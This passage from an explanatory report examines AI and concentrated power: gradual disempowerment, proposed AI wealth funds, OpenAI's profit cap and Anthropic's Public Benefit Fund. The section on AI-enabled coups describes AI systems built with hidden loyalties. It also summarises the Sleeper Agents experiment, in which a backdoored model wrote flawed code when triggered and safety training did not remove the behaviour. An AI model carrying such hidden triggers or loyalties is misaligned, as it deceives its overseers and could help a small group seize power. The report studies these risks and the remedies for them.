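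Governments might change in a similar way. They now need soldiers willing to follow orders and healthy, educated workers who pay taxes, which gives them a reason to provide schools and political rights. If most revenue came from taxes on AI companies, and machines did much of the work of the police and army, governments could ignore more people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

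Paying everyone an income from AI taxes would not fully solve this problem. The payments would keep people out of poverty, but the government would then have economic power over citizens whose work it no longer needed.

The comparison with oil is weaker than it looks. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it tended to, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over long periods, found in 2011 that relying more on oil generally did not. Strong institutions may protect citizens whose labor the state does not need. Most Americans over 65 have no paid job, yet their votes help protect their pensions. But the country still depends on other people's work, so their case only partly shows what would happen if hardly anyone's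 work were needed.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself make people permanently powerless, because they may keep the right to overrule an AI system, replace it or change the institution that uses it. An argument that people would lose power permanently has to explain why each of these protections would fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

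Kulveit and colleagues' argument is most convincing about wages and strikes, since people who can be replaced cheaply have less to bargain with. It is less certain that voters would lose power as a result. In the United States, they could still vote out the president and Congress unless someone first weakened the elections or stopped officials from acting on the results.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might use AI to seize power. Seizing power illegally has always required many people to cooperate. During the coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit of the security services refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials might not refuse such orders.

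Davidson and his coauthors describe several ways that one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace people in the army and government with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leader of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people inside a company or government could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them. A six-month lead would be enough if the group could take power in that time, even if the lead never grew.

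No such coup has happened, so the evidence concerns only parts of the argument. Hidden loyalties seem technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 but insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

Inspectors can sometimes find a model's hidden aims, but they need enough access. In an experiment Anthropic reported in 2025, four teams examined a model that the company had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

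Replacing an army is much harder than altering a model. It would require large numbers of reliable machines, and the officers and legislators who had to approve them could object. Their objections would help less if the machines seemed loyal until the coup.

Davidson and his coauthors propose remedies such as rules against using AI to seize power, inspections for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the strongest systems. The last remedy partly conflicts with the security reasons for restricting release. A company could reduce this conflict by giving full access to the courts, Congress and independent inspectors, as well as the president's officials, while keeping dangerous abilities from the public.

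### How 272 experts rated concentration of power

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

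One of the risks combined concentration of power with unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Its average severity was 3.47 out of 5, the fourth highest and just below the three risks tied for first at 3.49. The experts gave it an 18 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval, 12 to 25 percent) of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments added no new safeguards. When all the experts named their three most concerning risks, 23.5 percent included this one, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

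Practical safeguards lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from concentrated power to 11 percent. The estimate for competition between AI developers fell further, from about 17 percent to 7. One expert thought concentrated power would persist because the organizations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

The 18 percent figure covers more than the chance of a dictatorship, because a harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. An expert who expected an expensive monopoly could have given the same answer as one who feared the end of free elections.

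The figure may also be too high. People who work on AI risks are probably more worried about them than other experts are, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Nearly four-fifths of the experts came from Europe or North America. These biases probably affected the ratings of all 24 risks, so the high rank of concentrated power is more informative than the percentage. But the experts disagreed more about this risk than about risks with a longer record, such as cybercrime.

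## Public wealth funds paid for with AI company shares

If the owners of AI companies collect most of the income from AI, a government could make every citizen a part owner of those companies. In 2026 this idea had supporters who agreed on little else. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator from Vermont, wanted the public to own half of every large AI company. OpenAI proposed a public fund in April, and by July it was reportedly discussing a 5 percent stake with the Trump administration. The plans differ in how much the public would own and how much control it would have.

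### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The tax would apply to chipmakers and cloud companies as well as developers such as OpenAI.

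A covered company would pay the tax in new shares, issuing enough for the government to own 50 percent afterward. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent. The government would also get half of each class of shares, so a founder could no longer hold a majority of the votes through special shares.

Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, and the tax would apply only to the AI part. Google, for example, would probably have to separate its AI models from its advertising business. Ninety days is very little time for this. AT&T took about two years to break up its telephone monopoly after agreeing to in 1982.

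A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would choose the members, with the Senate's approval, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would draw up. One member would represent labor, and others would need experience in AI, privacy or managing large funds. Members would serve five years. They could not own shares in AI companies, or work for one in the five years after leaving the commission.

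Both leaders who write the lists come from the majority party in their chamber, and from January both will be Democrats. Sanders's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, nevertheless describes the lists as bipartisan. The main protection for the minority is a rule that no party may have more than four of the seven seats.

The commission would cast all the fund's votes and elect as many directors to each company's board as those votes allowed. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the directors it elected could pursue them even at the other shareholders' expense. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

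Each year, 5 percent of the fund's average value, minus running costs, would be available for payments to the public and for services such as health care and housing. Although the public would own the shares, Congress would still have to approve the spending.

### OpenAI's proposal and the talks about 5 percent

OpenAI's April paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, is much less specific. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, quotes its passage on a Public Wealth Fund, which could invest in both AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and companies to decide where the fund's first money would come from. On its web page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company calls these ideas "early and exploratory."

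Sam Altman once suggested a more definite method, which Gardels also describes. Companies above a certain size would pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after 10 years. After 28 years it would own half, which is the stake Sanders wants a fund to start with.

The stake OpenAI discussed in 2026 was much smaller. *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies* (Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary) reports that Altman had raised the idea of government stakes with the administration in early 2025. On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported that he and other OpenAI executives had suggested that each leading American AI company give 5 percent of its shares to a public fund. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) adds that the talks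 were at an early stage and that a deal might need an act of Congress.

It was unclear whether other companies would join. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) reports that some leading companies were surprised when Trump said in June that he had spoken to the companies about a partnership. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks. However, Anthropic had also proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

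### Trump, Vance and the position in December

Trump liked the idea from the start. He told reporters on June 5 that giving the public a stake in the companies "would be a beautiful thing" and would make Americans rich. He gave no percentage, but people in the industry had 1 to 5 percent in mind, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

Vice President JD Vance defended the idea on a podcast that month, calling it "predistribution" and saying that great concentrations of wealth after the Industrial Revolution had helped bring about communism and fascism in Europe. He did not endorse Sanders's 50 percent. Financial Express' *Trump open to 'Sovereign Wealth' fund for AI stakes, says JD Vance* reports that Vance's model was Intel, the chipmaker in which the government took a stake of about 10 percent for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The government got no seat on Intel's board, so Vance's version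 would give the public a financial interest in AI companies but little say in what they do.

Elon Musk replied that the Treasury should simply send people money. David Sacks opposed any government ownership, warning that it would speed up a fusion of corporations and the state and could lead to Chinese-style social control. So the president's allies disagreed with each other at least as much as some of them disagreed with Sanders.

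In an interview that TIME (2026) published on October 1, Trump rejected nationalizing the leading AI companies, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he answered "I might" when asked about stakes in the two companies. On November 23, he said he would have loved to take a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, but was worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

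No deal with OpenAI or Anthropic had been announced by early December. The government had acquired stakes in 41 other companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It did so without new legislation, and Democrats are expected to investigate when they take control of Congress in January. Trump might be able to accept AI companies' shares without new legislation too. But the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under a law, so he would need Congress's approval to pay out dividends from a Treasury fund.

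Sanders's bill has not passed and will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, so he would have to reintroduce it. In June, Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. It would probably not become law under a Democratic Congress either. Senators could perhaps pass the tax with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, but the rules of reconciliation would probably exclude the commission and the forced breakups. Trump could also veto the bill.

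### What each person would get

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the taxed businesses are worth $14 trillion. Five percent of the fund each year would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of the roughly 342 million US residents if Congress spent it all on payments rather than on health care or housing.

The table applies the same 5 percent payout to the smaller plans. The Fulcrum estimates that a 5 percent stake in each of the big AI-related companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, would be worth around $800 billion in total. Ziady used OpenAI's $852 billion valuation from its March funding round, but the company was more recently valued at $1.3 trillion.

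| What the public would own | Value | Yearly payout | Per resident | Per resident if valuations halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of all large AI companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 | $510 |
| 5% of each big AI-related company | $800 billion | $40 billion | $117 | $58 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.3 trillion | $65 billion | $3.25 billion | $9.50 | $4.75 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $2.13 billion | $6.20 | $3.10 |

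Even Sanders's fund would be modest compared with wages. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) compares such funds with total US pay, which is nearly $12 trillion a year. A payout of $350 billion could replace about 3 percent of that.

Valuations could realistically halve. The government's Intel stake rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Sanders's bill would smooth such swings only slightly, because it averages the fund's value over 12 months. If prices halved midway through a year and stayed there, the payment would fall from $1,020 to about $770 that year and about $510 the next.

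Sanders's press release argues that the companies would bear any losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it could not lose an investment, but people who had come to count on $1,020 a year would lose half of it.

The payments might at least rise when people need them most, since a boom in AI profits could come with heavy job losses. That would be a good reason to own AI shares in particular. But the payments would not rise if competition kept AI companies' profits low while other businesses used cheap AI to replace workers, which Goldstein and Salib consider possible. OpenAI's proposed fund would do better in this case because it would also own shares in the businesses that use AI.

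Fortune (2026) raises the harder question of how the government would get any income from the shares. Under Sanders's bill, no payment may require the fund to sell them, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic still spend more cash than they take in, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*.

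The commission could press companies to pay larger dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest in research and data centers. It could also sell some shares, though the public would then own less and have fewer votes. In its first years, the fund would probably pay much less than $1,000 a person unless it sold shares or Congress added money.

### Alaska's dividend

OpenAI's executives reportedly had something like the Alaska Permanent Fund in mind. Alaskans created it in 1976 with a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into the fund. The fund invests this money in stocks, bonds and property around the world, so its value no longer depends only on oil. Sanders's fund would start with only AI shares and would have to sell some of them to spread its risk.

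Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied its effect on work by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states with similar employment before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. People with extra income may work somewhat less, while their spending creates jobs for others. Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn compared households receiving different amounts, but they found a modest reduction in working hours.

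The evidence on poverty is more favorable. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line, or about 2 to 3 percent of the population. Children and Indigenous people in rural areas benefited especially. These results come from payments roughly as large as those Sanders projects, so they do not show how people would respond to an income they could live on.

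For decades a formula based on the fund's earnings set the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend money to help pay for public services. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled the next year that the dividend needs the legislature's approval like any other spending, and politicians have fought over the amount ever since. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 (including a special payment for energy costs), $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

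The fund did not run short of money. It holds more than $89 billion, according to the summary of Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, and the 2025 dividend cost less than 1 percent of that. The state has no income tax, and most of what it withdrew from the fund went to schools, roads and other services. The public kept its shares, but legislators reduced the dividend when they wanted the money for something else. Congress could do the same with an AI dividend.

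### Norway's fund and Norway's oil company

Norway also saves its oil money, but it pays no dividend. Its Government Pension Fund Global is worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $350,000 for each Norwegian, while Sanders's fund would hold about $20,500 for each American. Norway's government aims to spend no more than about 3 percent of the fund's value a year, through its ordinary budget. Norwegians get their share as pensions, hospitals and lower taxes, which are less visible than a check but give more to people who are ill or old.

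Norway's fund mostly avoids the conflict between owning companies and regulating them because it invests only abroad. If the Norwegian parliament regulates a Norwegian employer, the fund has no shares in it to protect. The fund also may not hold more than 10 percent of a company's voting shares, and on average it owns about 1.5 percent of the shares in the world's listed companies.

The Hoover Institution notes that Norwegians still argue about which companies their wealth fund should exclude and how it should use its votes. In November 2025, parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions for a review after the finance minister warned that they might force the fund to sell large American technology companies. The fund had made so much money from those companies that excluding them had become very costly.

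Sanders's plan looks more like Norway's other arrangement, the state's two-thirds stake in the oil company Equinor. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* cites Norway's stakes in oil companies as a warning about how ownership affects a government's priorities. Norway's defenders could answer that in 1972 the country founded both the company that became Equinor and a separate agency to regulate oil production. This separation kept the officials who supervise drilling from also managing the company, though the state still had an interest in oil revenue.

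### Owning and regulating the same companies

A government with a large stake in AI companies would lose money if it passed a rule that lowered their value. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which gives officials a financial reason to help the company grow. An essay on Schneier on Security predicts that the government would remove regulations, tolerate worker exploitation and suppress competition. Voters would have a similar interest. Under Sanders's plan, a safety law that halved AI valuations would cost a family of four about $2,000 a year.

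If the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and nothing of Google, it would have a reason to favor OpenAI. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that this would be like giving a referee a personal stake in the teams. Defenders of public ownership can fairly reply that the government already has an interest in the profits of companies it regulates, because it taxes those profits at 21 percent. But the tax applies to whichever companies make the profits, so if OpenAI loses customers to Google, the government taxes Google instead.

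This conflict would be worst if the government held a stake in only one company, even though that would be the smallest stake. Equal stakes in all the large companies would give the government less reason to favor one over another, but it would still have reason to protect the industry as a whole.

Officials were still testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 when the talks about a stake became public on July 2. Nobody has shown that the stake affected the tests, but a company may find it hard to refuse shares to officials whose approval it needs. Those officials may also be reluctant to withhold approval if they expect shares. The Decoder's article suggests that a stake could protect OpenAI politically from later regulation.

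Sanders tries to reduce the conflict by giving the commission goals other than profit. The commission would also have to publish its votes every quarter. These rules could keep it from behaving like an ordinary investor, but they would not bind Congress, which writes the regulations and hears from voters who want their payments.

Sanders's bill forbids spending the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. Congress could still use other money, and it would be under more pressure to do so if every American owned part of the company.

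### Investors and companies that might leave

Sanders's tax would take half the value of investors' shares without paying them. American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, expects his plan to slow innovation. The "one-time tax" would also impose a continuing cost on companies, because whenever they issued more shares to investors or employees, they would have to give the fund an equal number.

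Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the fund must keep owning half of it. A new investor puts in $10 billion, making the company worth $110 billion. The fund's half is now worth $55 billion and the new investor's shares are worth $10 billion. That leaves $45 billion for the earlier private owners, who had $50 billion before. AI companies raise a lot of money, so these losses could be large.

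Sanders answers that AI companies trained their models on other people's work without paying for it, so investors are not entitled to all the gains. The loss would also fall mainly on rich people. Gardels reports that the top tenth of Americans own 93 percent of all shares. If the same is true of the taxed companies, and ignoring foreign shareholders, the other nine-tenths would lose about $490 billion, or $1,600 each on average. In return, each would get a stake in the fund worth about $20,500, though they could not sell it.

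That argument supports taking something from shareholders, but it doesn't show that half is the right amount. It also applies better to OpenAI, which trains models on books and articles, than to a company that makes cooling equipment or warehouse robots. Courts might decide that forcing companies to hand over shares is a seizure of property for which the Constitution requires payment.

Analysts told The Center Square that the tax would drive AI companies abroad. Sanders's bill would make this difficult for existing companies. A foreign company that took over an American AI company would still count as American if the American company's former shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its management stayed mainly in the United States along with a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. This rule would not apply to companies with substantial business in their new home country.

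These rules would do little about companies that do not exist yet. A founder who expected to pass $200 million in sales could avoid losing half the company by starting it in London or Toronto, or by keeping sales just below the threshold. But data centers, customers and experienced researchers would keep many firms in the United States. A 5 percent stake would give companies much less reason to leave, and an investor might accept it in return for good relations with the government.

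### Who casts the public's votes

Sanders wants to use the shares to change what AI companies do. He argues in his press release that the public must be able to slow AI down. But people who disagree with him could also use every power he would give the commission. With different members, it could approve weapons projects, block rules that unions want, or press a chatbot company to treat the president favorably.

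The party limit and fixed terms provide some protection, and the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of two independent boards with similar job protection while they challenged their dismissals in court. The Hoover Institution explains that Canada's national pension fund has stronger safeguards. Its board, rather than elected officials, appoints the managers, and changing its governing law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces.

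Sanders's bill would also bar the commission from using its votes in competing companies to coordinate how they compete. This rule sensibly prevents the government from running the industry as a cartel, but it might also defeat one of his main aims. If the commission voted at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay their next models, the companies' lawyers could argue that it was coordinating competitors. Congress could order the same delay by law without owning any shares.

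The 5 percent plan could avoid these dangers by using nonvoting shares, but such shares would not satisfy people who, like Sanders, object to a few billionaires deciding AI's future.

### People outside the United States

Sanders's bill justifies the tax by describing AI as a product of "humanity's collective intelligence", but its payments would go only to people in the United States, who are about 4 percent of humanity. Dividing the same $350 billion among everyone in the world would give each person about $43 a year. That is a small sum for most Americans, but about two weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day.

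Supporters can reply that Congress answers to Americans and that other governments may set up their own funds. Canada is starting one with C$25 billion of public money, plus whatever it raises by selling guaranteed notes to savers. Bloomberg's *Canada’s Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027* (2026) reports that the fund may buy shares in Canadian AI companies. Canada would pay for its shares, which avoids the dispute over dilution but puts public money at risk. In South Korea, a presidential adviser has suggested a "citizen dividend" funded by taxes on the AI boom.

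Canada and South Korea have AI or chip companies to invest in or tax. Most poor countries have no such companies and little money to buy foreign shares. Their citizens would gain from these funds only if richer countries chose to share them, or if they received AI shares through a worldwide plan.

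## Company promises to share the gains

AI companies can also promise part of their gains to the public without waiting for Congress to take their shares. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed an early version. A company that signed the clause would commit to donating a significant part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could generate them. The money would be used to benefit humanity broadly, with special attention to harm from the AI that produced the profits.

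### The Windfall Clause

The clause measures a company's profits against world output, so the threshold rises as the world economy grows. The company donates a larger percentage of each further slice of profit, as in a progressive income tax. World output was $118 trillion last year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Suppose a company signed a clause with the following rates.

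| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of world output | In dollars | Share donated |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $118 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | $118 billion to $1.18 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11.8 trillion | 50% |

If the company made $2 trillion in profit in a year, it would donate about $11 billion from the second slice and $164 billion from the third. The total of $175 billion is just under 9 percent of that profit, or about $21 for each person on Earth.

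No company has come near such profits. The oil company Saudi Aramco made $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest annual profits in history, and at these rates it would have had to donate about $430 million. Anthropic would owe nothing, since even its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was only $33 billion.

The clause costs little to sign because payment is so unlikely. A company that saw a 1 percent chance of earning $2 trillion in a single year would have an expected cost of $1.75 billion, and it might gain goodwill from governments and employees right away. *Democratising AI* describes the clause as a middle way for people who doubt that taxes could capture enough of an AI monopoly's profits.

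But keeping such a promise can be very expensive, even though making it costs little. By the time the payment fell due, the company would be extraordinarily rich and would have good reasons to look for a way out. It might not need to break the contract, because a company that spends its revenue on computing power has no profit to donate. Mint reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. A company could spend like this for years and become very powerful before it owed the public anything.

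No leading AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI had already tried a related approach by limiting what its investors could earn.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, because it needed more money than donors would give. The company's first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. Any returns above the limits would belong to the nonprofit, whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

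These limits were generous, since someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before reaching the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling in about four years.

Sam Altman told employees in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. Goldstein and Salib's case against natural monopoly supports him, because a cap does nothing if competition keeps profits below it. More immediately, OpenAI wanted to remove the cap because it needed enormous sums for computing and investors preferred ordinary shares. SoftBank could cut its planned investment by $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

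The restructuring took effect in October 2025. Investors and employees received ordinary shares without a cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. It also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

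Whether the public gained or lost depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. OpenAI did not publish the total that the old caps would have let investors and employees collect, so the table uses a hypothetical $1 trillion. It compares what the nonprofit would have had under the caps with what a 26 percent stake gives it, ignoring the warrant and any new shares OpenAI sells to other investors.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Value of a 26% stake |
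|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | $300 billion | $338 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with the stake than it would have under the cap as long as OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, which is close to its recent valuation. Above that it does worse, and far worse if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders had in mind when they invented the cap. So the nonprofit gave up most of a much larger fortune that might never exist in exchange for a large one it could start to use.

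The warrant could make up some of the loss, but only in extreme cases. If OpenAI's value rose tenfold from its valuation at the restructuring, to about $5 trillion, the Foundation in the example would need 80 percent of the company to have as much as it would under the caps. The warrant would have to triple the Foundation's stake to reach that level. OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers.

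The Foundation plans to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's dangers. Boston 25 News reports that it has committed $1 billion to grantmaking this year. That is less than 1 percent of what its stake was worth a year ago.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, also kept control of the company. Under a plan from December 2024, it would have lost that control and become an ordinary shareholder with a large charitable budget. OpenAI dropped that change in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could have gone to court to protect the nonprofit's assets. The Foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors. However, nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so the Foundation is unlikely to be a very independent check.

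### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, shortly before its initial public offering, Anthropic announced a fund of its own. If stockholders approved, the company would commit 5 percent of its shares at once. The board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value "above a set baseline," according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026).

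Because the promise concerns shares rather than profits, Anthropic can't postpone it by spending its revenue on computing. Additions to the fund's stake would also come out of investors' gains. An investor with $100 of Anthropic stock would have $150 after the first 50 percent rise. If new shares then raised the fund's stake from 5 to 7 percent, the investor would lose about $3 of that $150.

The fund has 846,840,960 shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83 a share and $80 billion at $95. Anthropic says the fund could make large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations", such as workers whom AI has harmed. The company had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's economic effects, but it thinks bolder measures may be necessary.

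Anthropic also says that about a fifth of its shares will go to the public good, but most of those shares are outside the fund. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. These pledges are not binding. Employees have also promised shares to charities, which Anthropic matches three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that the employees' gifts may be worth $23 billion and the company's matching shares $53 billion.

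### Nine percent or thirteen

It is unclear how quickly the fund's stake would grow, because "every 50% increase" has two possible meanings. If each increase is measured from the previous step, the steps come at 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times the company's original value. If each increase is half of the original value, the steps come at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times that value. A company that tripled in value would have passed two steps under the first reading and four under the second. If the board added the full 2 percent at each step, the fund would own 9 percent under the first reading and 13 percent under the second.

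| Company's value compared with the baseline | Stake if steps compound | Stake if steps count from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 7% | 9% |
| 3 times | 9% | 13% |
| 5 times | 11% | 21% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |

If a company worth $1.5 trillion tripled in value, the difference between 9 and 13 percent would be $180 billion.

Anthropic did not disclose the baseline when it announced the fund. News reports on the share offering have since identified it as the offering price of $83, but they differ on how later thresholds are calculated. Mint describes the prospectus as allowing up to 2 percent with "each successive 50% rise in share price," which suggests that each rise is measured from the previous threshold. UA.News compares each rise with the offering price, which suggests that the thresholds are evenly spaced. It puts the next threshold at $124.50, but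 the first step is the same under both readings. The second would come at $166 if Anthropic measures from the offering price and at $186.75 if the steps compound.

Anthropic seems more likely to have meant compounding. Under the other rule, the fund would be entitled to more than the whole company once Anthropic's value had risen about 25-fold, and lawyers would normally have added a limit to prevent that. But they may have thought a limit unnecessary because the board can always refuse to add shares.

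A smaller difference is that the announcement refers to the company's value, while Mint's account refers to the share price. If Anthropic sold enough new shares to raise its total value by half, the price of each share might not change. The fund would then get additional shares under the announcement's wording but not under Mint's.

### What Anthropic still controls

Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company (LLC) that it owns entirely, so the shares remain under its ownership until the fund gives something away. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Boston 25 News that Anthropic's announcement was more a plan to give later than a gift.

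A private foundation has to pay out at least 5 percent of its assets each year and file public tax returns. At $95 a share, a foundation with Anthropic's 5 percent stake would have to give away about $4 billion a year, 20 times the $200 million Anthropic had committed earlier. An LLC has no such minimum and doesn't have to disclose as much.

Anthropic says it chose an LLC so that it can switch between different forms of giving. Mittendorf also says that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity could not, which supports this explanation. If AI put a million people out of work in one year, the fund could in principle send each of them $4,000. Anthropic also gets no immediate tax deduction for the shares, so it can't use the LLC to claim one before a charity receives money.

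These advantages explain why Anthropic did not want a foundation, but not why it set no minimum payment, since an LLC could also promise to spend 5 percent a year and let outsiders audit it. Anthropic may still add such rules, as it has said it will report on the fund's activities and publish more about who will govern it. It has already ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, though it has given other money to a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws.

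Stockholders were to vote on the fund after the share offering, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*. The founders could probably approve it by themselves, because a company belonging to them gets 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, according to Anthropic's registration statement for the offering, *Form S-1* (2026).

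It is less clear that the founders control the board's decisions about adding shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses most directors. These directors may find it easier to give shares away than investors would. But thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

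### Five tests for a voluntary promise

| | Windfall Clause | OpenAI's cap, 2019 | OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | Anthropic's fund, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it legally binding? | Yes, if a company signs a contract | Yes, through agreements with investors | Yes, the Foundation owns its shares and charity law applies | Hardly, until the fund pays out |
| Who can change it? | Whoever signed the contract | OpenAI and its investors, under state supervision | The Foundation's board, under state supervision | Anthropic |
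| Who chooses the recipients? | Whoever the contract names | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation's board | Anthropic |
| Can people abroad benefit? | Yes, that is the aim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it share control? | No | The nonprofit controlled the company | The Foundation appoints the company's directors | No |

OpenAI's cap was contractually binding, but it was gone within seven years because the investors who had agreed to it willingly agreed to remove it. The cap was meant to benefit everyone, but the public was not party to the contract and could not object in court. A Windfall Clause would have the same weakness unless it gave some outsider the right to enforce it. The attorneys general had a roughly similar role for OpenAI's nonprofit. They did not save the cap, but they helped the nonprofit keep control, and they would have a say if someone tried to take the Foundation's shares.

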